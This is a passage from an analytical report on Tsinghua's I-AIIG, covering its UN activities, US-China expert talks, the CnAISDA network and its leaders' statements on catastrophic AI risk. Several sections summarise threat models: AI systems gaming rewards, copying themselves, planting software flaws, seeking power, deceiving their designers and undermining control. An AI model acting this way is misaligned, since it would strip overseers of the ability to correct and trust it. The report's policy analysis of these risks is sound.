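The institute could fairly reply that it was criticising governments, which have the power to make rules but choose to issue statements instead. A university has no such power, so nobody should blame the Forum for failing to pass laws. It is still reasonable to ask whether the Forum's ideas reach people who can use them, and the outcome reports are little help with that question. Each report records only what speakers recommended that year, so readers can't see which earlier recommendations were acted on. An institute that wants to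 judge AI governance by published indicators could easily fix this by opening each report with the previous year's proposals and what had become of them, starting with the three things that the Singapore panel expected by the end of 2025.

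## What does it do at the United Nations and in unofficial diplomacy?

China's government has traditionally preferred the UN to smaller groups of countries as the place to discuss AI governance, and much of I-AIIG's work abroad takes place there too. I-AIIG's *International Cooperation Network* page lists six UN bodies as partners: UNDP, UNESCO, the ITU, UN Women, the trade and development body UNCTAD, and the United Nations University (UNU). These partnerships can range from a joint research centre to a logo on a programme. I-AIIG's work with UNDP and UNU has produced the most.

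UNDP says it organised two sessions at the first Forum, one on sustainable development and one on international cooperation. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said his team had looked at more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science and found that only 0.1 percent of the effort had to do with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty and health. Thomas Davin of UNICEF pointed out that about half the world was offline. Developers therefore train AI mostly on data from rich countries, and the systems reflect those countries' problems and assumptions. The session on cooperation ended in agreement, without any commitments, that some form of AI governance was necessary and inevitable.

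The partnership also produced a yearly "bootcamp" for young people. UNDP's *Global Youngsters Put Forward Innovative AI Solutions for SDGs* (2021) reports that the first one attracted over 1,300 participants from more than 50 countries. Fourteen teams reached the final, with proposals on topics such as food waste and biodiversity. I-AIIG hosted another in 2022 that ran for five months, according to UNDP's *The Potential of Global Youth to Leverage AI to Advance the SDGs* (2022). The bootcamps are more education than diplomacy, but they probably suit a development agency better than drafting AI rules would.

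### The UNU Hub

United Nations University (UNU) is the UN's academic arm, a network of 13 research institutes. Its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, visited Tsinghua in February 2025, and the two universities signed a memorandum on cooperation there. UNU announced at the time that this would lead to a hub at I-AIIG, so the plan already existed when Marwala spoke at the institute's WAIC forum that July.

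The UNU Hub on Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development followed in April 2026. Marwala signed the agreement for UNU and Yang Bin for Tsinghua. According to I-AIIG's *UNU HUB* page, a hub is a formal collaboration in which a partner university does research, training and outreach on the UN's priorities. The partner doesn't become a UN agency, and a hub has no say in what governments decide at the UN.

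According to United Nations University (2026), the Hub's researchers will study how to monitor AI risks and evaluate AI ethically, and will publish jointly with UNU in a book series. The Hub also plans a dual master's degree and UNU internships for students who want to work in international organisations. It will hold forums and contribute to UNU's wider AI network. It is meant to benefit developing countries most, by training policymakers and young leaders.

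Liang Zheng runs the Hub jointly with Jaimee Stuart, the acting head of research at UNU's institute in Macau. The Macau institute also coordinates UNU's other two hubs in China, one in Hong Kong on humanitarian technology and one in Shanghai on AI and finance. Neither UNU's announcement nor I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) mentions a budget, a governing board or a starting date for the degree.

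In its first months the Hub mostly appeared as a partner in events. In July 2026 it supported a session in Geneva and then helped to organise I-AIIG's WAIC forum, and in September it helped to organise a session in New York. I-AIIG also helped to organise all three. Since I-AIIG hosts the Hub and one of its vice deans helps to run it, listing the two separately makes an event look a little more international than it is. The degree and the joint research would be a better test of the partnership, but in April both were still at the planning stage.

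### Around the Global Dialogue

I-AIIG's busiest period at the UN so far came with the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up the year before. At an earlier Forum, Xue had supported the idea of a cooperation mechanism inside the UN system, according to UNDP.

In March 2026, Xue Lan spoke at a consultation on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said that preventing risks and promoting development were "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda" (I-AIIG, *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance*, 2026). He also wanted countries to share more knowledge and make their rules more compatible. These are I-AIIG's usual positions, and the institute doesn't claim that his remarks changed the plans for the Dialogue.

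The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, and the UN's new scientific panel presented its first report there. IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings, summarised the report as a warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI. This gives some outside support to I-AIIG's 2025 claim that governance was falling further behind.

That day the institute held an official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which is based in Geneva. Nearly 200 people came, and I-AIIG (2026) lists 18 partner organisations, including the office of Kenya's technology envoy and the UN Foundation. The speakers included Stuart Russell and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the scientific panel, as well as a Chinese ambassador and the lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

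Russell argued for a "safe envelope" of internationally agreed limits on how AI systems may behave, within which companies would be free to innovate. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, wanted companies to give scientists more access to frontier systems and computing power. A panel that has to rely on what companies publish will find it hard to check their claims.

Xue said that excluding scientists from research because of their nationality went against the values of science. He proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from rival countries could work together on subjects such as AI safety. The phrase is probably a clearer translation of what the institute's 2025 report calls "security zones". He also asked national AI safety institutes to cooperate more closely. Washington restricts research ties with China, partly for fear that joint work on safety will also improve Chinese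 military or commercial systems. I-AIIG's account doesn't explain how a safe zone would address that fear.

The event produced no formal document. According to I-AIIG, the speakers agreed that the science of AI risk had advanced and that countries should cooperate more to prepare for the next Dialogue in 2027.

Two days later the institute held a smaller closed-door meeting on frontier AI in Geneva. According to I-AIIG (2026), more than 40 participants from governments, international organisations, universities and industry discussed whether current tests of AI models work and what would give developers a reason to behave responsibly. Infinigence AI is the only technology company whose representative I-AIIG names. If nobody from a frontier developer attended, the people whose incentives matter most were missing from the discussion.

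On 23 September, during the General Assembly's busiest week, I-AIIG took part in a two-hour session called "Governing AI in the Real World" at UNU's offices in New York. The other organisers were the UNU Hub, UNU's AI network, its Centre for Policy Research and an international association for safe and ethical AI. I-AIIG correctly calls it an "official" affiliate session of Digital@UNGA, a programme of digital events that the ITU and UNDP run around the Assembly. But ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* page describes these sessions as independently organised and lists about a hundred of them, including a reception given by Meta and a happy hour for young people. I-AIIG's summary describes the session as an expert discussion of practical approaches to governance, and mentions no agreement or new commitment.

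### Talks with Americans

Brookings and CISS have held the best-known unofficial talks on AI between Chinese and American experts since 2019. I-AIIG takes part mostly through Xiao Qian, who has posts at both Tsinghua centres. In June 2026 she appeared at a UN conference in Geneva with R. David Edelman, a former American official. In *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded there, his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass introduced her as Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the talks.

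Most of the Americans used to work in government. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, said at a Brookings event (2025) that he had led the US delegation for the past couple of years. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks. The teams have met in neutral countries.

The two teams began with military AI. By April 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they had accepted that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons needed appropriate human oversight and that people, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

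The teams then started a glossary, because they had found that each side needed to know exactly what the other meant. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government had published rather than trying to write shared ones. This was sensible, because if two governments promise to keep "autonomous" weapons under control but define autonomy differently, each can keep its promise and still believe the other has broken it. China Daily reports that the glossary came out in August 2024, and quotes the CISS fellow Dong Ting, who said the exercise helped to show where the two sides see risks differently. CISS counts three reports on terminology in all.

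The agenda has since grown to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from CISS, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw on the talks to suggest what the two governments might do next. Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake another country's technical failure for an attack. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a hotline for that situation. Officials would use it only to establish whether an incident is real and whether it is spreading, and would leave blame for later. They would send a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how sure they are of the cause, any signs of faked evidence and what they have done to contain the problem.

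Sun Chenghao of CISS thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would prefer that the two sides review those systems step by step to find where AI would be most dangerous. Dong wants governments to have a few hours to check a suspicious video before responding publicly. These proposals are modest and fairly specific, so they are more useful than another call for dialogue. Their weakness is that each government would have to believe what the other sent during a crisis.

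### Do the talks work?

It is hard for outsiders to tell what the meetings have achieved, because the teams have deliberately met quietly and most public information about their achievements comes from the organisers.

Qi writes that track II talks in general have had "tangible policy impact". The best evidence that these two teams' talks had an effect is that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, months after the teams had reported reaching the same view. But the United States had already adopted this principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The talks may have helped to show each government that the other would accept the principle, but they did not originate it.

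The governments' own first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, is evidence to the contrary. Hass calls it "shambolic" and says the two delegations were unprepared and had different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. By then experts from both countries had been talking for more than four years, and officials could have asked them what the other government wanted to discuss.

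Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust, and that outsiders can explore ideas for officials, who don't have time for 100-hour discussions. By that fairly modest standard, the talks seem worth the few resources they take. They may also have another chance to be useful, since Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue. Pekingnology later mentioned reports that the first official talks would take place in mid-September. CISS warned in a commentary that distrust could undermine them, noting that Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and that Alibaba had banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese database reported a "backdoor" in it.

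I-AIIG's leaders also talk with Americans through other channels. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) lists Xue, Xiao and Yang Bin among the Chinese participants in another unofficial dialogue in 2025. Xue and other scientists have also joined IDAIS, a series of meetings and statements on extreme AI risks.

### How CnAISDA began

I-AIIG has played a more direct part in CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. China wasn't among the ten founding members when those institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, gave several likely reasons why China had no institute to send. Bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role. Chinese leaders may not have wanted to copy an idea from Britain and America, and it would have been embarrassing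 to copy it and then not be invited.

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who both sit on I-AIIG's academic committee, called publicly for a Chinese AI safety institute in July 2024. That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed for months.

CnAISDA made its debut on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. I-AIIG hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that Yao founded, and Yao and Xue were both listed as speakers. China had sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the summit as Xi's special envoy, but the scholars presented the new body, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the official delegation as low-key. Some sources misdate CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, perhaps because Singer and colleagues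 published their study of it that month.

CnAISDA has eight members:

| Member | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | CnAISDA's main contact point and the base of Yao and Xue |
| Peking University | A university with a laboratory that works on AI alignment |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | A state-backed research group, on a US trade blacklist since March 2025 |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | A state-backed laboratory that tests frontier models |
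| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | A research institute and co-host of the Paris event |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's home institution |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | A think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | An industry ministry body that supports trade associations |

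Singer and colleagues were surprised that the list included the last of these, since it has little to do with AI safety. They suggest that it may be there to represent industrial development. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the list left out the two local institutes set up in Beijing and Shanghai the year before. Zeng, who leads the Beijing institute, is still involved through the Academy of Sciences, though.

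### What it called for

At the Paris event, CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative. It proposed that the UN be the central place for consultation and that AI safety institutes worldwide share what they learn about common risks. It also asked countries to work together against terrorists and criminals who use AI, and to help poorer countries build capacity for safety testing.

The most striking proposal, as worded in the English text, was that scientists and governments would agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity. Governments might agree, for example, that once a model can give a beginner real help with making a dangerous pathogen, its developer has to warn them and strengthen its safeguards. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its own model is fine.

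The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, is weaker. It calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold leaves less to the judgement of whoever gives the warning. It may just be loose translation, but readers of the English version could easily believe that CnAISDA had proposed something firmer than the Chinese text does.

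### What it has done since

According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget as of June 2025. It didn't test models itself, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff.

The same researchers revisited CnAISDA later that year in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They found that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's support. CnAISDA had also hosted well-attended panels at WAIC on technical subjects such as verifying international AI agreements. But it still had no staff or budget of its own, and the researchers concluded that it had taken little substantive action.

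On the evening of 18 July 2026, after I-AIIG's WAIC forum that morning, CnAISDA held a private discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with I-AIIG and CISS among the co-hosts. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the testing of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work.

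The technical content was an advance on the Paris launch, and it shows that people at Tsinghua now develop model tests as well as policy. But the work belonged to CnAISDA's member institutions. In its account, I-AIIG still describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and mentions no staff, budget or tests belonging to the network itself.

### A useful contact or a diplomatic front?

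Foreigners who wanted to discuss AI safety with China used to have to work out which institutions mattered. Before CnAISDA launched, Elmgren and Guest argued that a single official body would save them from spending time on groups with little influence, and would have established ways of consulting senior officials. CnAISDA partly fills that need. A British or Singaporean official now has a point of contact at Tsinghua, and may well reach someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously.

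Some of these contacts are older than CnAISDA, so its importance shouldn't be exaggerated. The local institute in Beijing met Britain's AI safety institute in October 2024. Elmgren and Guest themselves thought that for a narrow technical question, such as how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, foreigners could get much of the same benefit by going straight to the Chinese institutions that do the testing. A central contact is more useful for questions that involve several institutions or need an answer from the government. It is unclear how well CnAISDA can handle questions that need a government answer, because its exact relationship with the government remains vague.

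The more sceptical view is that CnAISDA lets China join international safety discussions without imposing binding requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues come close to this view, although they think CnAISDA's leading experts are sincerely worried. Its English-only website suggests that its founders had a foreign audience in mind.

One part of this criticism is a little unfair, because Britain's institute isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model either. But it has its own staff, who test models and can tell ministers and the public what they found. CnAISDA has to rely on its members to do this. Some do good work, but none has to report to it, and a foreign government can't be sure that one laboratory's result reflects China's official position.

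Both views seem largely right. CnAISDA is a good place to begin a conversation, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what Chinese companies do. The safety commitments that companies signed under its name at WAIC in 2025 largely repeated ones that 17 firms had made the previous December. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer whose signature foreigners most wanted, had signed the first version but was missing from the second.

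## What have its leaders said about catastrophic risk?

In an April 2024 speech translated by Geopolitechs, Xue Lan recalled that in 2020, the year I-AIIG opened, some technical experts thought it was too early to discuss AI governance. People were also less worried then about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans can. He said ChatGPT changed their minds by making them expect AGI much sooner. Xue did not focus on the worst risks at first, but by October 2023 he had put his name to one of the starkest warnings that senior scientists have published about AI.

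### The *Science* paper

That month, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argued for treating advanced AI as a danger to humanity. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Xue is one of the paper's 25 authors and listed I-AIIG as his affiliation. Three members of the institute's academic committee, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, are also authors.

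The argument starts from the race among companies to build AI that can pursue goals on its own. Someone could give such a system bad goals on purpose, or a well-meaning developer could do so by accident. Developers train AI by rewarding results, and the reward rarely captures everything they want. For example, a system rewarded for each customer complaint it closes may learn to close complaints without solving them. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in the laboratory may behave badly somewhere new.

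People might then be unable to correct it. A capable system could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world or plant flaws in software for later use. Bengio and colleagues add that people could also give control away gradually, without any plotting by the AI. Once AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies that pay people to check the AI's decisions will lose business to those that don't, and governments and armies will feel the same pressure. The paper warns that this could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

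The paper gives no probability for that outcome and says nobody knows how long the missing abilities will take to develop. The case for acting anyway is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. This argument is convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as making companies report accidents. It less clearly justifies halting development, which would also delay the cures and higher living standards that the paper predicts from AI.

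Under the proposals, companies and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. Developers of frontier models would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Testing alone isn't enough, because a model that shows no dangerous ability in one test might show one in a slightly different test. Governments would also give outside auditors access from the start of development, and would prepare to license or halt work on the most capable systems.

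One of the proposals looks a lot like agile governance. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed. Safety cases fit less well with Xue's usual advice to accept gaps in the rules and fix them later. Some mistakes can't be undone, so a developer has to make a safety case before going ahead.

### A speech at home

Xue gave his April 2024 speech to a Chinese academic conference on the digital economy, seven weeks before *Science* published the paper. He sorted AI's risks by level. He listed discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy for individuals, and the effects on jobs, incomes and energy use for society. National security came next. The highest level was the question of whether AGI might one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He also told the audience about the paper and its call for global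 governance.

Xue ranked the risks by how much is at stake, not by how urgent they are, and he said that people were currently more concerned about the direct effects. He also spent much of the speech on the weaknesses of China's AI industry, including its shortage of advanced chips, poor data, impatient investors and a widening gap with the United States.

Still, he could easily have given a speech on the digital economy without mentioning human survival. The subject was also less established in Chinese politics then than it is now. Official documents already called for AI to stay under human control, but *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates the Communist Party leadership's call for a system to oversee AI safety to July 2024.

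### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Xue has also signed several statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings where Chinese and Western experts agree on joint texts. Yao, Zhang, Russell and Yoshua Bengio started the series. The IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

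| Meeting | Main subject | Did Xue sign? | Did Yao sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Global coordination on frontier AI | No | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Yes | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people or escapes control | Yes | Yes |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tsinghua's report doesn't name him | Yes |

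IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (Beijing, 2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. Nor should any system seek undue power or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

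Governments would enforce the lines by making developers register large models and training runs, and by closing their markets to countries whose rules fell short. The main weakness is the wording, because a regulator can't test whether a system has "unduly" increased its power until somebody defines "unduly".

AI capabilities have also advanced faster than enforcement of the red lines. According to the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. That comes very close to the red line on cyberattacks and may cross it. The signatories expected that within a year, groups with minimal resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities.

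The *Science* paper mostly described what future systems might do, but the 2025 IDAIS statement from Shanghai reported that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Its signatories wanted developers to prove their models safe, and an international body to help verify that no system crossed the red lines.

### Safety as a public good

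At WAIC in July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a report it wrote with policy advisers whom Sheehan doesn't name. The Venice statement made a similar case two months later. Xue signed it, so it is more reliable evidence of his own view than the report.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Much safety research is like this. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a reliable test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would cost $100 million to develop and give each of ten countries protection worth $30 million. The test is worth $300 million to the group, but no country gains enough to pay for it alone. Each country also has a reason to wait and hope that another pays.

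Companies have even less reason to pay, because most of the protection goes to people who aren't their customers. The *Science* paper adds that a careful company may fall behind rivals that take more risks. The Shanghai report therefore recommended that governments fund risk assessment tools and libraries of safety resources, and share them through international networks of institutions.

This reasoning works well for research, which others can use once somebody has paid for it, but less well for restraint. If nine developers refuse to release a model that can help make a pathogen and a tenth releases one anyway, the nine refusals do little to protect the public. More funding for tests won't solve that problem by itself.

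The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), tries to address both problems. It proposes global funds for safety research and agreements on emergencies, under which national authorities would register models, report incidents and plan together for a disaster. Developers whose models passed an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability close to a red line, would have to make a safety case. The phrase "early-warning threshold" reappeared five months later in the English version of CnAISDA's first initiative.

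The signatories also wanted researchers to develop ways for one state to check another's safety claims, through audits, software records or features built into chips. This may be their most important proposal, because rivals are unlikely to accept limits they can't verify, but it is also among the least developed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), which Sheehan co-wrote, discussed the wider idea the following year.

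### On Capitol Hill

Xue's most prominent foreign audience was in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on the existential risks of AI with Xue, Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. I-AIIG dates the meeting to 30 April 2026. Its *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) describes the meeting as a joint warning and prints Xue's answers to Sanders.

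Sanders asked whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said that it had tried, but that its efforts were "fragmented" and not effective enough. He blamed the difficulty of foreseeing the risks, as well as fast-changing technology and rivalry between countries.

When asked what China was doing, Xue described agile governance, which favors nudging companies over punishing them. He made an exception for "clear danger to public interests". A model that might escape control would surely qualify, so his method leaves room for harsh measures, but he didn't say what they would be. He listed China's existing laws, regulations and voluntary company commitments, and admitted that the system still had weaknesses. Those weaknesses are large by the standard of the *Science* paper, which calls for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable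 consequences.

Given the title of the event, Xue's answers were surprisingly mild. He never mentioned extinction or loss of human control in the exchanges that I-AIIG published. He called only one prospect "frightening", a world in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else is poor. Zeng was much blunter. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. MIRI, an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection of quotations is optimistic.

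Xue also told Sanders that it was inaccurate to speak of an AI race between the United States and China. He reasoned that leading companies may come from other countries in future, and that the real contest is among companies to offer better services at less risk. But a race between companies doesn't rule out a race between countries, especially when the American and Chinese governments both support their own companies. His view is also hard to reconcile with what he has said in China. In April 2024 he called the widening gap with the United States a significant challenge to China's innovation system. In his speech on AI in society, published in July 2026, he described future competition and China's move from following technology to shaping it.

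### The *People's Daily* and after

Xue was more direct about catastrophe three months later in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. In Pekingnology's translation, he called loss of control the "most concerning" category of risk and said that both it and misuse had already begun to emerge. He said that people now often describe AI as a partner and that it might become a very powerful one, but he insisted that humans must keep ultimate control.

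He then raised, without prompting, the question of whether to pause. He said more and more people in the industry were asking it because frontier models might already have entered a dangerous phase. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer directly. He described a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody can know how capable it will become, and said that people must avoid reaching that stage. This is essentially the first of the Beijing red lines, now presented to a mass readership in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists him among the speakers at a forum in Shanghai that month that covered self-improving AI.

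His speech on AI in society appeared at almost the same time but had a different focus. He questioned the assumption that AGI within two or three years would automatically bring trillions of dollars in growth, pointing out that many companies had gained little from AI so far. He said almost nothing about catastrophe beyond a line about humans keeping final authority. The two positions are compatible, because slow adoption by hospitals and factories limits the economic benefits of AI but gives little protection against a model that helps criminals attack a power grid. Both audiences were Chinese, so the difference in focus must come from the topic.

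In October 2026 Xue wrote about catastrophic risk again, in an essay published by a Chinese provincial broadcaster. He complained that the world's safety institutes had split along geopolitical lines, that countries didn't recognise each other's tests, and that restrictions had disrupted joint research. He wrote that the resulting shortage of shared safety tools was a question of "survival", not an academic one, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws on a large scale. He wanted the new World AI Cooperation Organization to set up early working groups on weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. For the official talks between China and the United States, he favoured starting with a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks from frontier models.

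### Yao, Xiao and Liang

Andrew Yao has spoken about catastrophic risk more strongly than Xue, and for longer. According to Sheehan, he began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. His early public remarks could be quite general. For example, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release about the first IDAIS meeting from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, he calls for the world to work together on the safe progress of AI. MIRI records that by June 2025 he was warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and asking for attention to existential risks.

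The two men also differed in emphasis at I-AIIG's forum in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) reports that Xue talked about balancing development and governance, and the need for countries to communicate. Yao said regulations for the very largest models were urgent. Xue tends to see a failure of institutions, which requires coordination, while Yao, as a computer scientist, is more concerned with what the models will do.

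The difference has practical consequences for open models. The London statement that Yao signed calls for a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to test dangerous models and delay their release if necessary, and says this is particularly important for open models. Xue's October essay proposes large training programmes that build on the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models, and doesn't mention the danger of releasing them. The two positions could be compatible if someone tested the models first, but a delay would affect the Chinese companies whose models Xue wants to share.

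Xiao Qian writes about catastrophe mainly as a problem between governments. According to MIRI, she argued in April 2025 for rebuilding trust between China and the United States to "address the existential risks of AI", in an article on China-US Focus, a website aimed largely at foreigners. For Chinese readers, Xiao (2024) argued in *AI全球治理，应追求“两翼齐飞”* that global governance should fly on "two wings". She began with the needs of developing countries and China's own shortage of computing power and talent before turning to *anquan* (safety or security). This is roughly the contrast a sceptic would expect, but one article for each audience isn't enough to establish a pattern.

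Liang Zheng is not an author of the *Science* paper, and neither vice dean appears on the IDAIS lists for 2023 to 2025. Liang's absence doesn't show that he disagrees, since he works mainly on standards and industry. But it suggests that I-AIIG's reputation for concern about catastrophe depends heavily on Xue and on members of its academic committee, most of whom have their main jobs elsewhere.

### Personal views and the institute's position

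A job title next to a signature identifies the person who signed but doesn't commit their colleagues. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report on AI safety, lists Xue, Yao and Zhang on its steering committee and notes that contributors express their views in their individual capacities.

I-AIIG lists extreme risks among its research areas, held the 2024 forum on frontier AI and publicised the Capitol Hill meeting on its website as a warning about existential risks. None of this commits the institute to the proposals to license developers, halt dangerous projects or spend a third of research money on safety.

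### Is the concern only for export?

Xue's statements in Chinese about catastrophe are often stronger than those he makes to foreigners. He raised human survival at a domestic conference in 2024 and told the *People's Daily* that loss of control was the greatest concern, but he mentioned neither in his published answers to Sanders. In his case, this counts against some foreigners' suspicion that Chinese experts talk about catastrophe mainly abroad, to win goodwill or to slow down American companies while China concentrates on growth.

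Other Chinese sources also carried the warnings. Wen Hui Bao (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, described I-AIIG's 2024 forum as part of an effort to prevent "extreme risks". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：AI安全是“全球公共产品”，全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) states that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though that description comes from people who wanted the meeting to succeed.

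The later statements are weaker evidence of conviction than the earlier ones. Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control at WAIC on 17 July 2026, so Xue took little risk by doing the same in a Party newspaper two weeks later. In his October essay, Xue also praises Xi's proposals at length and accuses the leading technological power of using the language of governance to disguise a blockade. He adds that China timed its offer of safety governance well, because others were cutting back, and that this helped its plan win recognition. He treats safety as a diplomatic opportunity here, though he may still think the danger is real. Similarly, Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA's leading experts sincere but think the government supports them mostly because it wants a role in global discussions.

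Xue's audience seems to affect what he says about America more than what he says about catastrophic risk. In Washington he spoke of common interests, but in the *People's Daily* he said there was currently little reason to expect more from the United States on governance.

The larger gap is between the joint statements Xue signs and the remedies he proposes himself, in either language. The joint statements call for licences, mandatory audits and the power to stop development. At a forum in Shanghai on 5 July 2024, according to Concordia AI (2024), Xue proposed more money for safety research, agile governance, self-regulation by industry and cooperation between experts. Ya-Qin Zhang suggested there that 10 percent of AI research and development should go to safety, although he had signed two texts asking for at least a third. Ji Weidong, a law professor in Shanghai, supported the larger figure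 at the same forum, so it wasn't taboo in China. Zhang and Xue may have been asking for what they thought they could get.

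## How close is the institute to the Chinese government, and does it influence policy?

Xue probably has a good idea of which proposals the Chinese government would accept, because he has advised it on AI since at least 2017. I-AIIG is part of a state university rather than a government body, and several people connected to it have held public office. These ties give the institute a chance to influence policy, but also give the government ways to influence the institute.

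### Ties to the party and the state

The central government appoints Tsinghua's president. In December 2023 the State Council gave the post to Li Luming at the rank of vice minister, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023). Singer and colleagues add that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. These ties apply to Tsinghua as a whole, so they don't make I-AIIG unusually close to the government.

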